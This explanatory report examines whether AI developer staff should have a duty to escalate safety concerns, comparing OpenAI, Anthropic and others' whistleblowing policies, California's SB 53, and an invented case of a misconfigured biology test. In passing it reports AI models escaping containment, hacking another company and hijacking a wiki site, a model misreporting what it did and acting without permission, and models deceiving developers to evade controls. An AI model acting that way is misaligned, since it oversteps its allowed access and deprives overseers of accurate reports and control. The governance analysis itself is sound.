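# Duties of AI Developer Staff to Escalate Safety Concerns, Scaled by Seniority and Access

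## What a duty to escalate is, and who knows what inside an AI developer

A duty to escalate is an obligation to take a safety concern to someone with more power to act on it. Accountants, doctors and nuclear plant operators already have such duties. Whether AI company staff should have them too is a newer question. It mainly concerns frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before such a company releases a model, its employees test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it might evade human control. They see the results before anyone outside the company, which may publish only part of them.

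Whether AI developers' staff should have a duty to escalate safety concerns became a public question in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". The New York Times reported, in an article carried by The Irish Times, that one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat that this was "what we've all been saying", and that researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed the subject in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Should these employees have to report what they know, and to whom? Should a chief executive, or a researcher who holds the raw test data, have a greater duty than a colleague in sales?

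### What counts as escalation

To escalate a concern is to take it to someone who can do something about it. Those group chats were not escalation, because a researcher who confides in twenty equally powerless colleagues has not reached anyone who can act. Some AI workers did escalate by urging their top executives to pause development, as The Irish Times reported. An internal report goes to a manager, compliance team, safety committee or board within the company, and an external report goes to a regulator, legislator, independent evaluator, journalist or the public.

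Some safety concerns are easier to verify than others. If an employee thinks a colleague set up a test wrongly, somebody can check the records. But well-informed people disagree about whether the company is moving too fast, and it is harder to say what a duty to report that concern would require, since the executives have probably heard it already.

### Permission, protection and duty

People debating whistleblowing often conflate permission to speak, protection for speaking, and a duty to speak. One way to distinguish them is to ask who does wrong, and when. If an employee has permission, she does no wrong by speaking. If she has protection, her employer does wrong by retaliating, which means harming her in any way because she spoke, from firing her to leaving her out of meetings. If she has a duty, she does wrong by staying silent.

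California's transparency law for frontier AI allows certain employees to report dangers and protects them when they do, but places the duty to report on the company. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large developer to run an internal channel through which these employees "may" report anonymously, and it bars retaliation against them. They don't have to use the channel. The company, however, must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if the risk is imminent, as the law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

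But a company can report only what it knows. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets such laws, lists "employee escalation" among the ways it may detect an incident, along with automated monitoring and user feedback. The company therefore relies partly on employees to meet its legal duty, but SB 53 does not require those employees to report what they know.

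Companies mix the categories in their own documents too. Anthropic gives staff a permission in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by promising that no non-disparagement clause (a contract term against criticising the employer) will stop them from raising safety concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff are "always free" to go to an outside authority, and nobody may retaliate against them for doing so in good faith. OpenAI also asks staff to raise safety concerns that ordinary discussion has not settled, and it expects managers to escalate promptly. Whether that expectation amounts to a duty depends on what happens to a manager who doesn't pass a report on promptly.

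Having one of the three does not guarantee the others. An employer can require its staff to report dangers and then do nothing when a manager sidelines someone who did, which is a duty without protection. It can also protect everyone who speaks up without faulting those who keep quiet.

### Where a duty comes from

A duty to escalate can have several sources, and what follows from breaking it differs with each.

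- **Moral:** a hiker who finds a footbridge washed away ought to warn the people walking towards it, whatever the rules of the path.
- **Professional:** a licensed engineer who hides a fault that endangers the public can lose her licence.
- **Contractual:** an employee whose contract requires him to report security breaches can lose his job for keeping quiet about one.
- **Legal:** in many US states a teacher who suspects child abuse must report it, and commits an offence by failing to.

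One person may owe several of these duties at once, and the duties can conflict, as when an employee has signed a confidentiality agreement but believes that strangers are in danger. AI researchers don't need a licence to practise, so professional duties currently do little to constrain them.

A duty to escalate is mostly undefined until someone specifies how serious the danger must be, how sure of it the employee must be, who must be told, and by when. The duty also needs to specify whether an employee fulfils it by telling her manager or must do more. Under a graded duty, these terms vary from person to person, and employees with greater authority, greater access to information, or both have heavier obligations.

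### Authority and access

Authority is the power that a person's position gives to decide, stop or correct something. Access is what a person can see in the course of the job, such as test results, incident logs or board papers. Combining the two into a single scale of seniority does not work well inside an AI developer. For example, an evaluator, who tests models for dangerous abilities, may be the only person who has read the record of an alarming test, but she cannot delay a release. The chief executive, who can cancel the release, may never hear of the test.

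Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, make this gap central to their case for outside checks. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for judging and limiting severe risks from its models. They write that the people who carry out a framework know things about it that essentially nobody else does, and they count senior management, the board and employees on unrelated projects among the uninformed. They assert this about AI companies without measuring it, but they cite earlier work suggesting that employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from upper management. If so, executives are unaware of some problems because their own staff chose not to report them.

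The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coverage depends on the task the company has assigned, rather than on seniority or access. A first-year evaluator would qualify, but a vice-president of sales presumably would not, and nor would an engineer on another team who happens to open an alarming log file.

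### The chain from test to board

Job titles differ between companies, but a test result usually passes through people in the same few roles before a release. The EU's code of practice similarly has developers assign responsibility for severe risks at five levels, beginning with a supervisory board and the executives, according to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*.

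OpenAI described its own chain in its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. The company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so the details below may change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still includes the main bodies, which are the safety group and the board committee. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

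**Researchers and evaluators** work closest to the model. According to OpenAI, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its researchers use model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems. Researchers and evaluators can see what the model answered, where the software crashed and which settings were on. They may be able to repeat a test if they have the time and computing power, but they do not make release decisions.

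**Their manager** normally sees the results after the team has tidied them, and also sees things the evaluators may not, such as the launch schedule and what other teams are asking for. OpenAI's rules for release decisions do not mention team managers, but managers have informal power. They can decide whether anyone has a free day to rerun a test, and can influence what goes into the report.

**The safety committee** works from that report. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, which receives the test results along with any observations that should affect how to read them. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or it can ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts. But if nobody has written down that a test went wrong, its members have little reason to ask for more evidence. The group has no veto, and OpenAI's leadership, which appoints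 its members for one-year terms, can decide without it.

**Executives** decide whether to proceed. At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, read the report and the criticism and make the final decision. Executives see more of the company than evaluators do but know much less about each test.

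**The board** may learn of a decision only after it is made. Anthropic's two decision-makers share an approved risk report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Both bodies must approve the report beforehand if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparison with the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models and had many other times asked for more information or data.

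Many employees outside this chain also have some access. Anthropic gives unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of its staff and lightly redacted ones to everyone with regular clearance. Any OpenAI employee may ask for a summary of the test results and of the safety group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. These employees mostly see other people's conclusions, and a summary will not include a wrong setting in a configuration file unless the summary's author knew about it.

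Concerns do sometimes reach senior leaders. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over problems that its researchers had raised during internal testing. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. In that case the tests had revealed the problems, but senior leaders would find it harder to notice a fault in the test itself.

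### The faulty-test case

The following case is invented, and later sections return to it.

A large frontier developer in California is nine days from releasing a new model when an evaluator reading the logs finds that her team ran a test with the wrong settings. The test measures how far the model could help a person with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. The team used the ordinary version of the model without software tools, when it should have used a version that almost never refuses a request, with tools attached. The ordinary version refused many of the questions, and the scoring program counted every refusal as a failure to answer. The score came out below the company's danger threshold, and the report containing it has already gone to the safety committee.

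The evaluator does not know what a correct run would show. She tells her manager the same day. He listens and says the date will not change, but does not say whether he will tell anyone else. The safety committee, the executives and the board know only the score.

Settings like these matter in real tests. OpenAI says its evaluations for dangerous abilities should use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best supporting software available. Even then, it treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The score in the invented case is therefore poor evidence that the model is safe, though it is also no evidence that the model is dangerous.

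Nobody has been harmed, and the model has deceived no one. On those facts, there has been no critical safety incident as the California Legislature defines the term, so the company's 15-day period for reporting one to the state has not started.

The case leaves these questions open:

- Has the evaluator done all she must by telling her manager, or does she have to go past him?
- The manager now knows what she knows, and he controls the team's time. Does he owe more than she does?
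- The members of the safety committee hold a report that they have no reason to doubt. Should they have asked how the team ran the test?
- Can an executive be at fault over something nobody told her?
- An engineer from another team hears the story over lunch. Does he have to do anything about it?
- If everyone inside the company who learns of the fault lets the date stand, may the evaluator go to a regulator? Must she, and how sure would she have to be that a correct run would come out differently?

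## What AI developers now ask of employees, managers and executives

In the faulty-test case, the evaluator has told her manager, who has not said whether he will tell anyone else. Each person's next duty depends first on their employer's rules, which most AI developers keep private. Of the nine companies graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a whistleblower policy by the summer.

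OpenAI and Anthropic both give managers a specific duty to pass concerns on. OpenAI asks less of everyone else and gives executives no specific duty. Anthropic's policy covers fewer kinds of concern but does more to ensure the board hears about the most serious ones.

### What OpenAI asks of everyone

OpenAI first published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced that three-page policy with the thirteen-page Raising Concerns Policy, which applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. Under the new policy, a researcher who holds the raw test data has the same responsibilities as a colleague in sales.

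OpenAI uses firmer wording when it asks staff to report misconduct than when it asks them to raise AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law or company policy, or creating a workplace hazard. OpenAI asks staff to raise it in one place and writes "We expect you to tell us" in another. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI only asks staff to raise these concerns, and only if discussion has not settled them. In the policy's introduction, however, OpenAI writes more firmly that anyone who sees a serious safety risk to society "should speak up".

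OpenAI counts leaking to the media as misconduct, so it expects staff to report a colleague who talks to a journalist, but it only asks them to report a gap in its safety testing.

An employee who ignores either request faces no stated penalty, but OpenAI threatens to discipline or even dismiss anyone who retaliates against a person for speaking up. It protects reports made in good faith, which for a safety concern means the employee reasonably believes it needs more attention. The evaluator easily meets that standard, because she doesn't have to show that a correct test would have produced a different result.

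OpenAI also tells staff how to decide when to drop a disagreement. They should ask whether colleagues made the decision with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice for someone who thinks the company is moving too fast and has already lost the argument. It works poorly in the case of the faulty test, because the safety committee may have meant well and debated at length, but it relied on a misleading score.

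OpenAI adds that staff should still raise safety concerns about a decision or process, so the evaluator has good reason to continue. A more hesitant colleague could read the same page and stop. She would also find the questions hard to answer because she wasn't at the committee's meeting.

### Investigations for misconduct, reviews for safety

When OpenAI receives a report of misconduct, it aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and determines whether anyone broke a law or policy. Barring unusual circumstances, OpenAI updates the person who made the report within 30 days. In some kinds of cases, including those involving retaliation, it may check in again 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished that person for speaking up.

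A safety concern gets a review instead, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. The Compliance team and experts in the subject consider whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that they are and leave the decision alone. They may also take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". OpenAI sets no deadline for the review and warns that some employees will not be completely satisfied with the result.

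One reason to treat the two differently is that an investigator can establish whether someone took a file but can't settle whether a model is safe enough to release when well-informed colleagues disagree. The review also suits the faulty test in one respect, because the safety committee plainly lacks information it needs. Compliance ought to send the evaluator's concern up. But the release is nine days away, and Compliance could take longer than that without breaking any stated rule.

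The employee probably could not get a deadline by calling the problem misconduct. OpenAI counts intentional breaches of its AI safety policies as misconduct, along with breaches of the law, and lists other noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern. An honest mistake with the settings would go to review. If her manager knowingly let the score stand, that might be misconduct, but an update due within 30 days could arrive three weeks after the release.

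She could also skip Compliance and write to a member of the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in the ordinary course of research and launches, and says they are often best resolved there because resolving them takes a lot of context. If she does go to Compliance, she has no guarantee that the group will see her concern.

### OpenAI's managers and executives

OpenAI expects managers to listen, take concerns seriously and "promptly escalate issues through the appropriate reporting pathways". If the manager in the faulty-test case does nothing beyond listening, he has not met these expectations.

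OpenAI doesn't define "promptly" or name the person a manager must tell about a safety concern, and it states no penalty for a manager who fails to pass one on. It might discipline him anyway, because it defines misconduct to include any breach of company policy. Still, the document's warning against punishing an evaluator who raises a concern is much plainer than its warning against ignoring her.

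The policy has no separate paragraph on executives, though an executive who manages people presumably has the same responsibilities as any other manager. The policy doesn't require executives to ask about problems at the levels below them, or Compliance to tell the board about any safety concern, however serious.

OpenAI may have firmer rules in private documents. Its Frontier Governance Framework refers to an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which contains procedures for judging an incident's severity and notifying the right teams. Those procedures begin once someone has identified a potential incident, so they would not by themselves require anyone to report a badly run test.

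### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. It covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not made public, cover other illegal acts and misconduct, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to raise concerns. Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thought it seemed to cover research partners and outside evaluators too.

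The channel an employee chooses affects how the company treats her concern. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists three:

- an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services
- a general forum for suggesting safety improvements
- an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Only the anonymous channel is specifically for reporting noncompliance. An evaluator who posted on the forum that the biology tests needed better settings might have made a useful suggestion without filing a formal report.

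Whether the faulty test counts as noncompliance would depend on what the company has promised about testing. If its framework commits it to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, the wrong settings break that commitment. If the framework leaves the method to the testers' judgement, the test is still bad science but may not be a violation. OpenAI's broader category of safety concerns would cover the evaluator in either case.

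Reports under Anthropic's policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan when AIWI wrote. Reports about the officer's own conduct go to Anthropic's president. This arrangement is awkward when an employee thinks that the decision on a risk report rested on a bad test. The officer shares that final decision, so she would be reporting to someone who may have to reverse himself. But she isn't accusing him of anything, so her report would not obviously go to the president.

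Under the February 2026 version, managers must now immediately escalate the reports they receive. The board gets quarterly updates and must also get prompt notice of substantiated reports that involve a material safety risk.

"Immediately" is stricter than OpenAI's "promptly" because it gives a manager less room to delay or investigate first. The companies differ more in how reports reach the board. Anthropic's directors should learn of some reports whether or not an executive thinks they need to, while OpenAI lets Compliance judge when the board's committee should hear of a report.

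Still, because of the words "substantiated" and "material", Anthropic's board might not hear about the faulty test until after the release. The logs would quickly substantiate the evaluator's claim about the settings, but it is harder to show that the error creates a material safety risk without a correct run. If the company waits for that run before it tells the board, the directors will learn late about a fault that can hide a danger. The company could avoid this by treating an unreliable biology test as a material risk in itself.

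The sanctions that Anthropic has described are for retaliating against people who report concerns, not for failing to report them. In its late 2025 response to a survey, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic said that its policy set out disciplinary consequences for anyone who retaliates and a procedure for investigating claims of retaliation.

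### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

**Google DeepMind** has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct, which covers outside workers as well as employees, lists channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. In the late-2025 survey, Google DeepMind said its internal policies covered safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken, as well as pressure to suppress such concerns. It also said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives a final outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators if it misses these deadlines. That would be a stronger promise than either OpenAI or Anthropic has published. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 2 out of 10 for giving feedback within three months. Because the policies are private, outsiders can't tell whether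 the survey answer or the score is more accurate.

**Meta** has a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that only the people it covers can read. In its answers to the 2026 survey, the company said it was developing a further protocol for AI risks. Employees could report breaches of Meta's safety framework, or a substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and could do so anonymously. Every report would eventually reach an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If Meta adopts the protocol in that form, its senior AI executives will find it hard to claim they never received a report.

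**xAI** has no public policy either. It has said that its employees are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. In the late-2025 survey, it said its internal policy covered violations of law, but it chose none of the options for wider safety concerns. It named no specific forms of retaliation that the policy forbids and gave no timelines for handling a report. An xAI evaluator who found the wrong settings in a biology test might have nowhere to send a formal report unless the error also broke the law.

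The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Microsoft in the index, but it names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of high transparency about internal whistleblowing. It says such companies publish annual whistleblowing statistics. It gave all nine developers it graded a zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work.

Among the companies further down the index, Alibaba's code of ethics states that employees should report violations to a compliance officer. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblower policy but has not published it. The institute found no published policy from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

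### What the outside assessments measure

The Future of Life Institute scores each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, drawn mostly from international standards for whistleblowing systems. The earlier scores below come from its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and the later ones from its 2026 index.

| Company | Late 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 |
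| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The institute checks whether staff have safe channels for reporting, whether the company forbids retaliation and whether it investigates properly. Its scores are therefore evidence about how companies protect staff who report. None of the 29 points concerns a duty to report, so adding or dropping a rule that every manager must report would not change a company's score.

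The scores are also less precise than their decimal points suggest. Google scores higher than OpenAI partly because of survey answers that outsiders cannot check against the policy itself. OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way communication looks like a mistake, because its policy describes an Integrity Line through which Compliance can reply to someone without learning who they are. OpenAI also gets full marks for its deadlines, although they appear only in its procedure for misconduct and are not promised to someone who raises a safety concern.

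AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, and judged that OpenAI had wholly or partly taken up 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations on the old version. OpenAI said it was already rewriting the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI welcomed the separate category for safety concerns, and the larger role for Compliance in place of the Legal team, whose job is to protect the company.

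AIWI's remaining criticisms are more directly about whether a concern would reach someone with power. An employee who disagrees with the outcome of a review has no stated right of appeal and no direct path to the board's safety committee. OpenAI doesn't explain how independent Compliance is from the executives whose decisions it may have to question. The policy also lacks some commitments SB 53 requires, including quarterly reports to officers and directors and a separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. AIWI notes that OpenAI may do these things without having written them down.

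The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for reports about executives, but AIWI found no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. OpenAI's policy supports AIWI's finding, since it lists no separate channel for complaints about executives. OpenAI does promise to check for conflicts of interest and says that it may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations.

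A good policy is also of little use to employees who don't know about it or don't trust it. *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's campaign to get these policies published, reports that a large share of insiders interviewed did not know or understand their company's internal system. AIWI gives no figures, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group may be warier of their employers than most. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also complained that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They criticized Meta most harshly, saying it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

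After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, AIWI's co-leader made a similar point in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), arguing that the firings exposed the risks of self-policing. OpenAI said that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not fired them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

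### Changes since the summer of 2026

In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The bodies that can receive safety concerns under the Raising Concerns Policy still exist. But Compliance relies on "relevant subject matter experts" to judge them, and some of the obvious people to ask about a biology test may now work elsewhere in the company.

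On 16 September, OpenAI added a second way to report when it announced *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* recounts that Reuters had revealed in early September that the company's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki site and that OpenAI officials knew but chose not to disclose it. Under the framework, any employee "may" flag an incident, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate.

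The framework's deadlines apply only to publication. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, but has set no timetable for complex ones. The framework permits employees to report concerns but doesn't require them to, so a researcher who sees a model hide its mistakes and tells nobody has not broken it. It also wouldn't help with the faulty test, because the model in that case did nothing unexpected.

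The table shows what each company has published, or has told the Future of Life Institute, about who must do what with a safety concern.

| Company | Employees | Managers | Executives and board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked to raise concerns that discussion has not resolved | Expected to escalate promptly | No separate duty; Compliance may refer a concern to leaders or the board's committee |
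| Anthropic | Can report noncompliance with the safety framework | Must escalate immediately | Board gets quarterly updates and prompt notice of substantiated reports involving a material safety risk |
| Google DeepMind | Can use the channels in Google's code of conduct | Not public | Not public |
| Meta | Would be able to report under a protocol in development | Not public | Chief AI Officer and Director of Alignment and Risk would receive every report |
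| xAI | Can report violations of law | Not public | Not public |

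## The case for protecting staff and obliging the company instead

Until the spring of 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

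That June, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their models, have financial reasons to avoid oversight, and have only weak obligations to tell governments anything. They wrote that until governments oversee the companies properly, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements, they said, stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

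They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no withholding of vested equity from people who criticise it
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise risks in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

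The signatories accepted one limit on their own freedom by agreeing that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it before going public. This limit applies only to staff who want to speak and doesn't require anyone to do so.

Whistleblowers also wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, about OpenAI's agreements with staff. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) describes their allegations that OpenAI required staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for whistleblowing. OpenAI said it had since corrected the agreements. The whistleblowers could appeal to the SEC because securities law already protects people who report violations to it, but someone worried about a dangerous model had no equivalent law to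 rely on.

OpenAI answered the open letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial. It already had an anonymous hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, as The Decoder reported.

California legislators used the letter to argue for requiring more of companies. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted it at the start of an analysis of SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to set up safety programmes before training them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic had supported and two industry groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had opposed.

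### Why not oblige the employee?

The letter's signatories wanted protection for reasons that also make up most of the case for placing the duty to report on the company. They neither asked for a personal duty nor argued against one.

When an employee warns people about a dangerous model, everyone it might have harmed benefits, but she bears most of the burden. Kokotajlo at least knew how much he stood to lose. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, as Sayidali and colleagues recount. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues may have no way of knowing who is right, but they still have to decide whether to raise their own concerns. A duty to report would penalize them for staying silent without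 making it any safer to speak.

The penalty for silence would also tend to fall on the wrong people. An employer or a court would have to show that the person knew about the danger, which is easiest to prove against whoever handled the raw data. In the faulty-test case, the evaluator has read the logs, while the executives know only the score. If California fined anyone who knew of an invalid safety test and kept quiet, the evaluator would be an obvious target. The chief executive would have a good defence, even though he could easily stop the release. The evaluator may also have more to lose, for instance if her visa depends on her job.

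The signatories found ordinary whistleblower protection insufficient because, they said, some dangers break no law. Lawmakers can protect reports of those dangers too, and leaving the boundary vague does fairly little harm, since an employee who reports something too minor keeps her job and only wastes some of the compliance team's time. But if the same vague words define a duty, an employee who misjudges the boundary and stays silent has broken the law. Legislators could avoid this by limiting the duty to breaches of existing law, but then it would miss many of the dangers that made people want it. Some professions manage with vague duties because decades of disciplinary cases have worked out what the words mean, but AI developers have had no such cases.

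A duty can also discourage late reports. Suppose the evaluator said nothing for a week and then changed her mind with two days left. If she had a duty to report promptly, reporting now would mean admitting she had broken it, an admission she wouldn't have to make if she only had a right to report. Lawmakers could promise to forgive late reports, but she would need to know about that promise and trust it.

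A company can carry the burden better than its staff can. It can pay a fine out of revenue, hire people to look for problems, and combine what its evaluators, security staff and customers know. A deadline for reporting incidents also gives its executives a reason to want bad news quickly. But the law can weaken this incentive by counting the deadline only from when the company discovers an incident, because a company that is slow to learn of its problems then isn't late.

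### What SB 53 requires of companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes close to putting this view into law. It covers companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and gives heavier duties to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk tests and the results with each new model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their own models internally.

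A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

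The company's reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger, apply only to critical safety incidents, of which the Legislature lists four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
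- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these can happen before anyone is harmed. If a model escapes containment and hacks another company, as OpenAI's models did in July, its developer may not have to report it under this definition. That is a problem for anyone who wants companies to carry the duty to report, because a warning is most useful after a near miss.

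Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer, including a failure to follow its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue. The law sets no penalty for an employee, manager or executive who knew about an incident and said nothing.

### What SB 53 allows employees to do

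SB 53 gives the most protection to covered employees, the staff whose assigned work includes these risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. They can also report violations of SB 53. In either case, they need reasonable cause to believe that their information shows the danger or violation.

Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and independent evaluators are not on the list. A developer cannot punish these reports or use a contract to prevent them, so the kind of agreement Kokotajlo refused to sign could not lawfully stop a covered evaluator from going to the Attorney General.

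Other employees keep California's general worker protection for reporting lawbreaking, including violations of SB 53. They don't get the additional protection for reporting dangers that break no law. Protection under SB 53 depends on an employee's role, but the law gives nobody a personal duty to report. Developers must notify covered employees of their "rights and responsibilities" under the whistleblower section, although the section doesn't require those employees to report anything.

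Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, which is a lower bar than reasonable cause. The company must update her monthly on its investigation and response, so she can judge whether to take the concern outside. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any she has accused of wrongdoing.

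If the company punishes a covered employee, she can sue. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. Without a rule like this, an employer can give another reason for a dismissal and leave the employee to disprove it. A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial, and must consider whether the company's actions would frighten other covered employees into silence. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

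The evaluator in the faulty-test case is clearly a covered employee, and her manager probably is too. She would find it hard to show a specific and substantial danger because she doesn't know how the model would score on a correct test. She may have a better case for reporting a violation if the wrong settings broke a commitment in the company's framework. If the company publishes the low score at release, it may also break SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the company will find it harder to rely on that exemption once a manager knows the test was wrong.

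### Is SB 53 too narrow?

Sayidali and colleagues criticise SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. Under the law's definition, an employee who thinks a model could help someone kill ten people is not warning of a catastrophic risk. The same is probably true of an employee who thinks a chatbot is harming children one at a time, since those harms don't come from a single incident. The safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January would have had trouble relying on SB 53 for her child-safety concerns unless she could also point to a violation.

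SB 53's strongest protection also does not cover some people who know about a danger. An engineer from another team who hears about the faulty test over lunch has the weaker protection, even if he understands biology better than the evaluator does. He is safer reporting that the company broke its framework than reporting his actual worry, that the model might help someone build a weapon.

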